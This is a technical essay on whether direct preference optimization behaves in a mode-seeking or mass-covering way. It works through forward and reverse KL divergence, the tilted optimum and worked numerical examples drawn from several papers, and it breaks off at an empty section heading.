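# Whether direct preference optimization is mode-seeking or mass-covering

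## The DPO loss, its target and the two directions of KL divergence

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred by a person, or by another model standing in for a person. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually takes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO keeps the first stage and replaces the other two with a single classification loss on the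 comparisons.

Some researchers describe DPO as mass-covering, meaning roughly that it spreads probability over everything an ideal policy would produce. Others describe it as mode-seeking, meaning roughly that it concentrates probability on a few favoured responses. Both descriptions refer to an ideal policy and a measure of distance from it, so these need to be defined first.

### The regularized objective and its optimum

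A policy is the language model regarded as a probability distribution: policy(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with the complete response y. The reference policy, written pi_ref, is the model as it stands before preference training, and DPO measures every change from there. The reward r(x,y) is a number for how good the response is. Nobody observes rewards directly. People only make choices, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the choices to the rewards:

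```
P(y1 beats y2 | x) = exp(r(x,y1)) / [exp(r(x,y1)) + exp(r(x,y2))]
                   = sigma(r(x,y1) - r(x,y2)),   sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))
```

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Because these probabilities depend only on the gap, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

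Given a reward, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

```
J(policy) = average of r(x,y) over y from policy  -  beta * KL(policy || pi_ref)
```

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p || q), is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over responses y drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes when p and q are swapped. The coefficient beta sets how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy to the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also matters because a reward model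 is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on.

It takes two lines to find the best policy. Fix one prompt, drop x from the notation, write the KL penalty out as an average and collect the terms. Then divide the denominator by its own sum Z, so that it becomes a proper probability distribution:

```
J(policy) = -beta * average over policy of log[ policy(y) / (pi_ref(y) * exp(r(y)/beta)) ]
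          = -beta * KL(policy || pi*)  +  beta * log Z

where  pi*(y) = pi_ref(y) * exp(r(y)/beta) / Z
and    Z = sum over all y of pi_ref(y) * exp(r(y)/beta)
```

Z does not depend on the policy, so maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing KL(policy || pi*), which reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals pi*. This pi* is the tilted optimum, meaning the reference shifted towards high reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the same algebra more slowly. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and pi* as the posterior.

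The tilt can be steep. The odds between two responses under pi* equal their odds under pi_ref times exp(gap/beta), where the gap is the difference in reward. At beta = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. At beta = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the same gap multiplies them by about 22,000, although it means only that people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time. The target can therefore be sharply peaked, and a policy that matched it perfectly would look concentrated for that reason alone. The tilt also cannot give any probability to a response that has none under pi_ref.

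### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for pi* is hard to use as it stands, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

```
r(x,y) = beta * log[ pi*(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ]  +  beta * log Z(x)
```

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. The troublesome term beta * log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and only the gap between rewards counts, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice, expressed through pi* and pi_ref and nothing else. DPO puts the trainable policy in the place of the unknown pi* and minimizes the negative log-probability of the choices that people actually made:

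```
L_DPO(policy) = - average over the data of
    log sigma( beta * log[ policy(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_w|x) ]
             - beta * log[ policy(y_l|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x) ] )
```

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The quantity beta * log[policy(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)] is called the implicit reward. Lambert stresses that DPO does fit a reward model, which people often miss. The reward model is the language model itself, compared with its own earlier state.

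At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then at beta = 0.1 the implicit rewards become +0.069 and -0.069, the predicted preference rises to 53.5% and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had fallen to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth, because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards.

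Despite this freedom, the minimum of the DPO loss is pi* in the ideal case, where unlimited comparisons link all the responses to one another and the policy can represent any distribution. This follows from a proof by Rafailov and colleagues that, if the reference gives every response some probability, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy through the implicit reward. The proof treats rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt as the same.

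Real models do not have that freedom. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, observe that the derivation assumes a "tabular" policy, one with a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A transformer has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, so it belongs to a restricted policy class, a set of policies that may not contain pi*. The dispute over mode-seeking and mass-covering is about policies that differ from pi*, either because the class excludes it or because training has not reached it.

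### The two directions of KL divergence

When a policy cannot reach its target, it matters how one measures the remaining distance. There are two ways of putting pi* and the policy into a KL divergence:

```
forward KL:  KL(pi* || policy) = sum over y of pi*(y) * log[ pi*(y) / policy(y) ]
reverse KL:  KL(policy || pi*) = sum over y of policy(y) * log[ policy(y) / pi*(y) ]
```

The forward KL averages over the target. If pi* gives a response a probability of 0.45 and the policy gives it one in a million, that single term adds 5.9 to the sum. A response that the policy produces and the target lacks adds almost nothing directly, and it raises the divergence only by taking probability away from responses that the target contains. The reverse KL averages over the policy, so it heavily penalizes producing responses that the target lacks but only lightly penalizes missing responses that the target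 contains.

To see the difference, suppose that a prompt has five possible answers, numbered 0 to 4 from a single line to several pages, and that users like either the shortest or the longest and have little use for anything in between. The reference probabilities are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, highest in the middle. Let beta be 1 and the rewards 4.91, 1.10, 0, 1.10 and 4.91. The exponentials of the rewards are about 135, 3, 1, 3 and 135. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and normalizing gives a tilted optimum of 0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.45, with one peak at the shortest answer and another at the longest.

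Now the policy can have only one peak. It has one adjustable number, p, and the probability it assigns to answer k is the chance of k heads in four tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The reference is the member of this family with p = 0.5. The table gives the best member by each measure, with natural logarithms throughout.

| | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
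|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Best by forward KL (p = 0.5) | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 1.57 | 1.77 |
| Best by reverse KL (p = 0.027) | 0.896 | 0.099 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 6.08 | 0.70 |

Minimizing the forward KL within this family means matching the target's average answer, which is number 2, so the forward KL selects p = 0.5. The resulting policy gives some probability to both peaks, but it most often produces answer 2, the least likely answer under the target. The reverse KL selects a policy that gives the shortest answer about 90% of the time and almost never gives the longest, though the longest holds 45% of the target's probability. The mirror image, at p = 0.973, does equally well. In the first sense of the terms, a "covering" fit keeps some probability wherever the target has a lot, while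 a "seeking" fit concentrates on one peak.

The same numbers confirm the algebra of the regularized objective. At p = 0.5 the policy is the reference, so the penalty is zero and J is the average reward, 1.16. At p = 0.027 the average reward is 4.51, the penalty is 2.28 and J is 2.23. J has risen by 1.07, exactly as much as KL(policy || pi*) has fallen. The forward KL, by contrast, is lowest here at the reference, so a method that minimized it would stay there and gain none of the extra reward.

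Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, draw the same contrast with smooth curves. They call the forward-KL fit "mean-seeking", since it places its mass around the mean of the target's peaks, and they consider the reverse-KL fit better for generating text. The contrast holds for a policy that can have only one peak. A language model can give high probability to both a short answer and a long one, so the example shows which fit each direction of KL favors under a tight restriction and doesn't predict what a large model will do.

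### A warning about names

The meanings of "forward" and "reverse" vary across papers. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds a family of preference losses from different divergences and states that DPO corresponds to the "reverse KL". However, its formula averages over the target, so it is KL(pi* || policy), which most of the literature calls forward. The appendix calls KL(policy || pi*) "forward" and assigns it to EXO, the method that Ji and colleagues propose as an alternative to DPO. Elsewhere, Han and colleagues describe EXO as minimizing the reverse KL in the usual sense. They note in a footnote that their order of arguments departs from convention. *f-PO* and the paper by Ji and colleagues make the same claim about DPO, although their labels make them appear to contradict each other.

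Gopalan and colleagues make a similar slip, or at least use a different convention. They prove that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, and they call this a "reverse-KL" projection. But their formula puts the true preference probabilities first and the model's second, which is KL(truth || model), usually called the forward direction.

The RLHF objective also involves two divergences that are easy to confuse, both with the policy as the first argument. One is the penalty, KL(policy || pi_ref), which is part of J from the beginning. The other is KL(policy || pi*), which appears only after J is rearranged. Papers call both "reverse KL", though Korbak and colleagues point out that they are different quantities. To avoid confusion, the discussion below writes out both arguments wherever the direction matters.

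### The puzzle

DPO starts from J, and maximizing J means minimizing the reverse KL, KL(policy || pi*). The derivation uses only the solution of this problem, pi*, which also minimizes KL(pi* || policy) and any other divergence that is zero only when the two distributions agree. The direction of the divergence from pi* therefore has no effect on the DPO loss, and gives no reason to expect DPO to behave like the reverse KL. The direction of the penalty towards pi_ref does matter, since it gives pi* its exponential form.

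DPO's training procedure, however, suggests forward KL. Reverse KL is an average over the policy, and estimating it normally requires samples from the policy, but DPO draws none during training. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues describe its loss as a maximum likelihood objective. Maximum likelihood usually minimizes forward KL. Korbak and colleagues note that standard supervised training minimizes KL(data || model). Ji and colleagues accordingly argue that DPO minimizes KL(pi* || policy) and is mass-covering. The opposing view is that DPO is mode-seeking because it also pushes down the probability of rejected responses, which ordinary supervised training never does.

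DPO maximizes the likelihood of the preference labels, whereas supervised training maximizes the likelihood of the responses themselves. For each pair of responses, the policy implies a probability that the first is preferred, and the divergence in the result of Gopalan and colleagues compares this with the probability that people prefer it. That divergence is a forward KL between distributions over two outcomes, while KL(pi* || policy) compares distributions over every response the model could write. The mass-covering argument needs a step that leads from the first divergence to the second.

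## What "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" can mean

Calling DPO mode-seeking or mass-covering can mean at least four different things. The terms can describe the policy training ends with when the model cannot represent the tilted optimum, the order in which responses gain probability during training, or the effect of the penalty that ties the policy to the reference. They can also just mean that a trained model gives less varied answers than it did before. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a method can be mode-seeking in one sense and mass-covering in another.

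### Where the fit ends

Ji and colleagues make their claim about where training ends up. They accept that KL(pi* || policy) and KL(policy || pi*) have the same minimizer in principle, and attribute the difference in practice to an "expressivity gap" between pi* and what the network can represent. Testing this kind of claim for DPO would mean taking a policy class that excludes pi*, minimizing the DPO loss until it stops falling, and checking whether the result lies near the best member by forward KL or the best member by reverse KL. The coin-tossing family with its two-peaked target showed where those two members lie, but it didn't involve the DPO loss.

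If the class contains pi*, the claim doesn't distinguish the two divergences, because a perfect optimizer reaches pi* under either one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When they fitted a single Gaussian, a bell curve with an adjustable centre and width, the contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering appeared. When they gave every outcome its own adjustable probability, both directions of the KL divergence could approximate a complicated target well. A language model is somewhere between these cases.

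A single Gaussian fitted by minimizing reverse KL does not always concentrate on one peak. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) fits one to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8. The fit covered only the wider component when the centres were 6 apart, but when they were 4 apart it spread over both components and the low-probability region between them.

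A fit that copies one component exactly has a reverse KL of about log 2, or 0.69, because the mixture is only half as dense there as the fit. This value barely changes with the distance between the components. The reverse KL of a broad fit grows with distance, because a wider gap puts more of the fit's probability where the mixture has almost none. At a distance of 4, a Gaussian centred midway with a standard deviation of 2 has a reverse KL of about 0.35, so it is a better fit than a copy of one component. At a distance of 6, the best broad fit has a reverse KL above 1, so the copy is better.

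Minimizing the forward KL matches the mean and variance of the target, so in the closer case it would give a centre midway between the peaks and a standard deviation of 2.2. The two directions can therefore produce nearly the same curve, even in the kind of restricted class textbooks use to contrast them. A fit that covers both peaks doesn't prove that someone minimized the forward KL.

### Which responses rise first

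*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms to describe how a model changes during training. It compares several ways of learning from preferences that all have the same optimum in theory, though reaching it would take full coverage of the possible responses and infinite computation. Real training stops well short of that, so the path a method takes toward the optimum affects the result. In this paper, a "mode-seeking" method quickly accumulates probability on a subset of the high-reward responses. A "mode-covering" method raises the probability of all the high-reward responses together, so it is slower to build up a lot of probability on any of them.

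They formalize this for categorical distributions, in which every outcome can have its own probability. The claim about end points has no content in that setting, so the two claims are independent.

Three responses are enough to see the effect. Suppose that pi* gives a and b 0.45 each and c 0.10, while the policy starts at 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. Each response has an adjustable score, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, as in the last layer of a language model. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the scores at these rates:

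```
minimizing KL(pi* || policy):
    rate for y = pi*(y) - policy(y)

minimizing KL(policy || pi*):
    rate for y = policy(y) * ( log[ pi*(y) / policy(y) ] + KL(policy || pi*) )
```

The reverse-KL rate is multiplied by policy(y), so the score of a response that the policy rarely produces barely changes, however much the target favors it. The table shows how both runs progress.

| | Minimizing KL(pi* \|\| policy) | Minimizing KL(policy \|\| pi*) |
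|---|---|---|
| Initial rate for a | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Initial rate for b | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Probability of b when a first reaches 0.45 | about 0.10 | about 0.02 |
| Highest probability that a reaches | about 0.49 | about 0.74 |
| Final probabilities of a, b and c | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |

Someone who stopped the reverse-KL run when the probability of a was 0.74 would conclude that it had collapsed onto one answer, but more training would slowly correct the imbalance. The path also depends on the starting probabilities. If a and b had started equal, they would have risen together under either divergence, because nothing would have distinguished them.

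Testing this claim requires recording the probabilities of several good responses throughout training, not just at the end, from the same start and against the same target, and checking whether some become much higher than others. The example compares only the two divergences, so it doesn't show whether DPO's updates resemble either column. That depends on how DPO's loss affects the rejected responses.

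### What the penalty toward the reference does

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) discuss a different divergence, the penalty KL(policy || pi_ref) in the regularized objective. They regard it as mode-seeking and say it reduces diversity, so they propose f-DPO, which lets a developer replace it with another f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(policy(y)/pi_ref(y)) over responses drawn from the reference, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Both directions of KL are f-divergences, as are many other measures of distance.

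Their derivation repeats that of DPO with a general f. Maximizing the average reward minus beta times the divergence links the reward to the optimal policy through the derivative of f:

```
r(y) = beta * f'( optimum(y) / pi_ref(y) ) + constant

penalty KL(policy || pi_ref):   f'(u) = log u + 1
                                optimum(y) = pi_ref(y) * exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

penalty KL(pi_ref || policy):   f'(u) = -1/u
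                                optimum(y) = beta * pi_ref(y) / (L - r(y))
```

Here L is the number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. L cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as Z does in ordinary DPO. This works only if f' is undefined at zero, which ensures that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability. Both KL penalties satisfy this condition, but total variation and chi-squared distance do not.

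Changing the penalty changes the target, so the second optimum differs from the tilted optimum pi*. Ji and colleagues instead keep pi* fixed and ask how DPO measures the distance to it. DPO could therefore be "mode-seeking" as Wang and colleagues use the term and "mean-seeking" as Ji and colleagues use theirs, and both papers could be right.

How much the penalty's direction matters depends on beta. Suppose the reference gives 50% each to two responses, a and b, with rewards of 0.5 and 0. At beta = 0.1, DPO's usual penalty makes the odds of a against b e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the optimal policy produces a 99.3% of the time. With the forward KL, KL(pi_ref || policy), as the penalty, it produces a 91% of the time and b 9%. A smaller beta removes most of this difference. At beta = 0.01, the forward-KL penalty also leaves b with only 1%.

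GX-Chen and colleagues give two more reasons not to expect mass-covering behavior from a forward-KL penalty. First, the gradient of the average reward minus that penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. Second, if two responses have the same reward, either a forward-KL or a reverse-KL penalty leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model.

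Blaming the penalty for lost diversity is also a problem because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. KL(policy || pi_ref) therefore starts at zero, and the penalty alone would keep the policy there. In the experiment by Omura and colleagues, a single Gaussian had to imitate a reference that it could not match, whereas a language model trained by DPO can match its reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that the pressure to concentrate comes from the reward and that the KL penalty only opposes it. Increasing beta brings pi* closer to the reference. At most, then, KL(policy || pi_ref) opposes this pressure less effectively than some alternative would, and the two-response example supports that weaker claim at moderate values of beta.

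Omura and colleagues share the premise that the penalty is mode-seeking but draw the opposite lesson, because they want more of the effect. They split KL(policy || pi_ref) into the cross-entropy between policy and reference minus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out it is, and multiply the entropy by a coefficient alpha. Setting alpha below 1 rewards spread less. At alpha = 0.6, the Gaussian that had covered both components at a distance of 4 settled on one. Their preference-training method, H-DPO, carries the change into the DPO loss by using alpha times beta as the coefficient on the log-probability of the policy while leaving beta on that of the reference. Its optimum is

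```
optimum(y) proportional to pi_ref(y)^(1/alpha) * exp( r(y) / (alpha * beta) )
```

With alpha below 1, this sharpens the reference and the reward together. Lowering beta in ordinary DPO sharpens only the influence of the reward.

A fair test of a claim about the penalty would train policies on the same pairs with two different penalties and compare them at equal average reward. Comparing them at equal beta would confound the effect of the penalty's direction with that of its strength, because the same beta lets the policy move very different distances from the reference policy under different divergences.

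### Whether the outputs become less varied

Much of the recent literature uses "mode-seeking" to explain why a model trained on rewards gives similar answers over and over. Researchers can confirm this repetition by drawing many responses to the same prompts from the reference and the trained model and comparing their variety. They often also infer a direction of KL from it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning reduces diversity because it implicitly minimizes a reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same diagnosis, saying that the reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds.

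GX-Chen and colleagues begin a step earlier and ask whether the optimum itself is diverse. Often it isn't. Their analysis concerns reinforcement learning, but DPO has the same pi*, so it applies to DPO as far as DPO gets close to its target. Their main tool is the ratio between two responses under pi*, which is the reference ratio times exp(gap/beta). In terms of how often people prefer one response to the other, it becomes:

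```
pi*(a)/pi*(b) = pi_ref(a)/pi_ref(b) * [ P(a beats b) / P(b beats a) ]^(1/beta)
```

At beta = 0.1, the exponent 1/beta is 10, so the target pi* multiplies the reference's ratio of a to b by the tenth power of the odds that people choose a over b. With a reward gap of 0.5, people choose a 62% of the time, which is odds of 1.65 to 1. The tenth power of 1.65 is about 148, so a and b are equally likely under pi* only if the reference produces b about 148 times as often as a. A 55% preference for a multiplies the ratio by more than 7.

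Small differences in reward add up across many responses. Suppose that the reference gives ten responses 10% each, and that their rewards run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. People choose the better of two neighbouring responses only 52.5% of the time. At beta = 0.1, the target pi* nevertheless gives the best response 63%, the next 23% and the third 9%. Its entropy is 1.04, compared with 2.30 for the reference, which corresponds to a drop from ten equally likely answers to fewer than three. A policy that matched pi* exactly would look strongly mode-seeking to anyone who counted its distinct answers, even though the KL divergence between the policy and pi* would be zero in both directions.

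Reinforcement learning often uses a much smaller beta. GX-Chen and colleagues take 0.001 as a common value, at which a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by about 10^43. A response that is 10^43 times less likely than another will effectively never appear in a sample, even though its probability is above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the regularized optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference does. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability is not enough to prevent collapse in practice.

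Beta can also determine where the target distribution peaks. In one example by GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model gives a response with reward 0.75 a log-probability of -4.05 and a response with reward 1.0 a log-probability of -5.95. The two are equally likely under the target when beta is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The lower-reward response is about 4 times as likely as the other at beta = 0.5, and the higher-reward response is about 22 times as likely at beta = 0.05. Both have substantial probability only when beta is in a band around 0.13.

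When rewards are equal, beta has no influence on the ratio. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one 0. If the reference produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favored from the start.

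The shape of the target explains the preference for 1, but perhaps not the whole result. With equal rewards, pi* keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the target still contains some 2s unless the model almost never wrote 2 before training. If it does, something about the optimization must have removed them. If the minority of runs settled on 2, that would also suggest that the optimization affected the result.

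GX-Chen and colleagues also changed the target without changing the type of penalty. Their method takes the good response that the reference produces most often, z, and replaces the reward of every other good response y with r(z) + beta * log[pi_ref(z)/pi_ref(y)]. The extra term offsets y's lower reference probability, which makes all good responses equally likely under the new target. With this change, many runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often while still minimizing reverse KL.

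Kruszewski and colleagues did the reverse experiment, holding the target fixed and changing the divergence. They started from a language model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can verify each proof, and took as their target the model's own distribution with all incorrect proofs removed. They then trained towards it with divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL. Models trained near the forward end solved the most theorems when allowed 256 attempts at each, while those trained near the reverse end were most often right on a single attempt. This is better evidence that the direction of the divergence matters than a drop in diversity alone, because the target cannot explain the difference. The experiment doesn't establish whether the effect comes from the limits of the network or from training that stopped early.

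The two groups also disagree about what a diverse policy should be. Kruszewski and colleagues consider their filtered target to be ideal because it preserves every correct proof at its original relative frequency. GX-Chen and colleagues see this as part of the problem, since correct solutions that were rare stay rare. A policy can be mass-covering with respect to pi* and still give most of its answers from one region if pi* concentrates most of its probability there.

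We therefore can't infer the direction of KL from lost variety alone. The loss may come from a sharp target that the policy matches well, from a reverse-KL fit to a broad target, or from a run that stopped while one answer had more probability than the others. For example, when Omura and colleagues lowered H-DPO's coefficient alpha from 1 to 0.8, the measured entropy of their trained models fell from 1.32 to 0.98, but they had changed the weight on entropy, not the order of arguments in a KL divergence. Inferring the direction from a trained model's outputs would require comparing them with pi*, but researchers usually compare them with the reference.

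## The argument that DPO minimizes forward KL

To get from preference labels to whole responses, Ji and colleagues replace the pair in the loss with K responses to the same prompt. They prove that as K grows without limit, the loss pushes the policy in the same direction as minimizing a forward KL would. They call DPO "mean-seeking" because of this result and the expressivity gap between pi* and the network.

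The theorem holds, but its conditions are some way from how people usually train with DPO.

### The loss for K responses

Take one prompt, draw K responses from the reference, and let a reward model score each of them. Ji and colleagues split beta into two coefficients whose product is beta. The coefficient beta_r divides the reward, and beta_pi multiplies the log-ratio between policy and reference. The loss then compares two distributions over the K candidates:

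```
label(i) = exp(r(y_i)/beta_r) / sum over j of exp(r(y_j)/beta_r)

u(y)     = [ policy(y) / pi_ref(y) ]^beta_pi
model(i) = u(y_i) / sum over j of u(y_j)

loss     = average over candidate sets of  - sum over i of label(i) * log model(i)
```

Three candidates with rewards 1, 0 and 0 have labels of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 at beta_r = 1. At the start of training every u is 1, so each candidate's share under the model is a third, and training moves these shares towards the labels. The loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss when K = 2, beta_pi = beta and a person's choice replaces the soft label.

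The loss is a cross-entropy, which equals KL(label || model) plus the entropy of the labels. The policy cannot change that entropy, so for any K, minimizing the loss means minimizing a forward KL between two distributions over K candidates.

### What happens as K grows

To get from K candidates to all possible responses, the proof uses a mixture of policy and reference:

```
blended(y) = policy(y)^beta_pi * pi_ref(y)^(1 - beta_pi) / C
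```

C makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing both sides by pi_ref(y) gives u(y)/C, and C cancels in model(i), so blended(y)/pi_ref(y) can stand in for u(y) in the loss. Because the candidates come from the reference, the law of large numbers fixes both denominators:

```
(1/K) * sum over j of blended(y_j)/pi_ref(y_j)
        ->  sum over y of pi_ref(y) * blended(y)/pi_ref(y)  =  1

(1/K) * sum over j of exp(r(y_j)/beta_r)
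        ->  sum over y of pi_ref(y) * exp(r(y)/beta_r)  =  Z
```

For large K this gives

```
label(i)  is close to  target(y_i)  / (K * pi_ref(y_i))
model(i)  is close to  blended(y_i) / (K * pi_ref(y_i))

where target(y) = pi_ref(y) * exp(r(y)/beta_r) / Z

KL(label || model)  ->  sum over y of target(y) * log[ target(y)/blended(y) ]
                     =  KL(target || blended)
```

The target here is the tilted optimum with beta_r in place of beta. Theorem 3.3 of Ji and colleagues is the same result for gradients. It holds for any policy, so it applies to every update during training as well as the end point. The proof moves the limit inside the average without comment, which is valid if there are finitely many responses and the reference policy gives each of them nonzero probability.

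The paper then sets beta_pi = 1 and beta_r = beta to simplify the analysis. The blended policy becomes the policy itself, the target becomes pi*, and the limit becomes KL(pi* || policy).

Han and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for every f-divergence. Each choice of f gives a loss over the K candidates, and that loss tends to the corresponding divergence between the target and the blended policy. DPO's limit is the forward KL because its loss is logarithmic.

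### The job of the normalizer

The loss for a single set of candidates has two parts:

```
- sum over i of label(i) * log u(y_i)   +   log( sum over j of u(y_j) )
```

The first part rewards the policy for raising the probability of well-labelled candidates, as supervised training would. The second part penalizes it for raising the probability of any candidate. Multiplying every u in the set by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss depends only on the ratios between them.

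With two candidates, this allows the policy to lower the probability of both responses as long as it lowers the rejected one more. The removed probability can go to any response outside the pair, and the loss for that pair does not depend on where it goes. A forward KL over responses, by contrast, always penalizes lowering the probability of a response that the target contains.

As K grows, the average of blended(y)/pi_ref(y) over the candidates approaches 1, because the blended policy's probabilities sum to 1. The second part of the loss then approaches a constant, leaving only the supervised part. Any probability removed from one candidate must be added to others, since the candidates now include everything the reference can produce, in the right proportions.

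Small sets give a poor estimate of this average. Suppose beta_pi = 1 and the policy has raised one response from 1% to 50% and lowered all the others by the same factor. The ratio is 50 for that response and about 0.5 for the rest. A pair drawn from the reference will not include the raised response 98% of the time, and its average ratio is then about 0.5 instead of 1.

### What holds for pairs

At K = 2, the forward KL in the result of Gopalan and colleagues covers only two outcomes. If people prefer y1 to y2 with probability P, and the policy's implicit rewards predict q, the average loss for this pair is KL((P, 1-P) || (q, 1-q)) plus a constant. In a restricted policy class, the policy that minimizes the pair-level KL can be far from the one that minimizes KL(pi* || policy).

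The example with five answers of different lengths shows how far. As before, the policy has one adjustable number, p, and gives answer k the chance of k heads in four tosses. Beta is still 1, so the blended policy is the same as the policy, but the reward of the longest answer drops from 4.91 to 3.81. Users still like that answer, but they now prefer the shortest answer to it three times out of four. The tilted optimum becomes 0.64, 0.06, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.21.

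Minimizing the forward KL, KL(pi* || policy), gives p = 0.286, and minimizing the reverse KL gives p = 0.027. Training DPO to its minimum on unlimited pairs from the reference, with labels at the Bradley-Terry rates, gives p = 0.493. In this family, the log-ratio between policy and reference is linear in the answer's number, so DPO reduces to a logistic regression with one slope.

DPO has barely moved from the reference, where p = 0.5. It lowers the forward KL from 1.52 to 1.50, while the best member of the family reaches 1.14, so DPO achieves about 6% of the possible reduction.

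The composition of the pairs explains this. Among pairs of two different answers from the reference, 69% compare two of the three middle answers. The rewards of those answers are symmetric, so these pairs don't favor a slope in either direction. The shortest answer beats the middle one 99% of the time and the longest beats it 98% of the time, which makes the two ends look almost equally good. Only pairs that compare the two ends directly show the difference clearly, and they are 1% of the total. KL(pi* || policy) instead weights each answer by its probability under the target, which puts 86% on the two ends.

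### More pairs do not raise K

The example already uses unlimited pairs, so the difference between 0.493 and 0.286 is not due to a shortage of data. DPO takes a logarithm for each pair and then averages the results, but the theorem requires many candidates inside one logarithm. Ten responses to a prompt yield 45 pairs, and training on all 45 still minimizes a loss with K = 2.

Raising K requires a different kind of data. Ji and colleagues sample four or eight responses per prompt from the reference and label them with a reward model. People could also supply the labels by picking a favorite from each set. If they chose each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r), their average choice would equal the soft label at beta_r = 1. K must be larger when the responses with high probability under the target are rarer under the reference.

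### Candidates from another source

Both limits in the proof are averages over the reference. If the candidates come from some other distribution mu, the denominators tend to different values. The same algebra then gives a forward KL between two other distributions:

```
KL( T || M )

T(y) proportional to mu(y) * exp(r(y)/beta_r)
M(y) proportional to mu(y) * [ policy(y)/pi_ref(y) ]^beta_pi
```

When mu = pi_ref, T is the target and M is the blended policy, as in the theorem. Otherwise, the loss multiplies both by mu(y)/pi_ref(y) before comparing them, so it gives the most weight to responses that mu produces more often than the reference does. A response that mu never produces has zero weight in both T and M, so the policy can give it any probability without changing the limiting loss, even though KL(pi* || policy) would change.

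In their experiments with a reward model, Ji and colleagues sample the candidates from the reference, so this condition holds. When they use preference data that others collected, they first fine-tune the reference on responses from the same domain or, where there are none, on the preferred responses in the dataset. This reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. For example, a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses may rarely write anything like the rejected ones. A case with three responses shows how the source of the pairs changes the final policy.

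### The policy in the theorem

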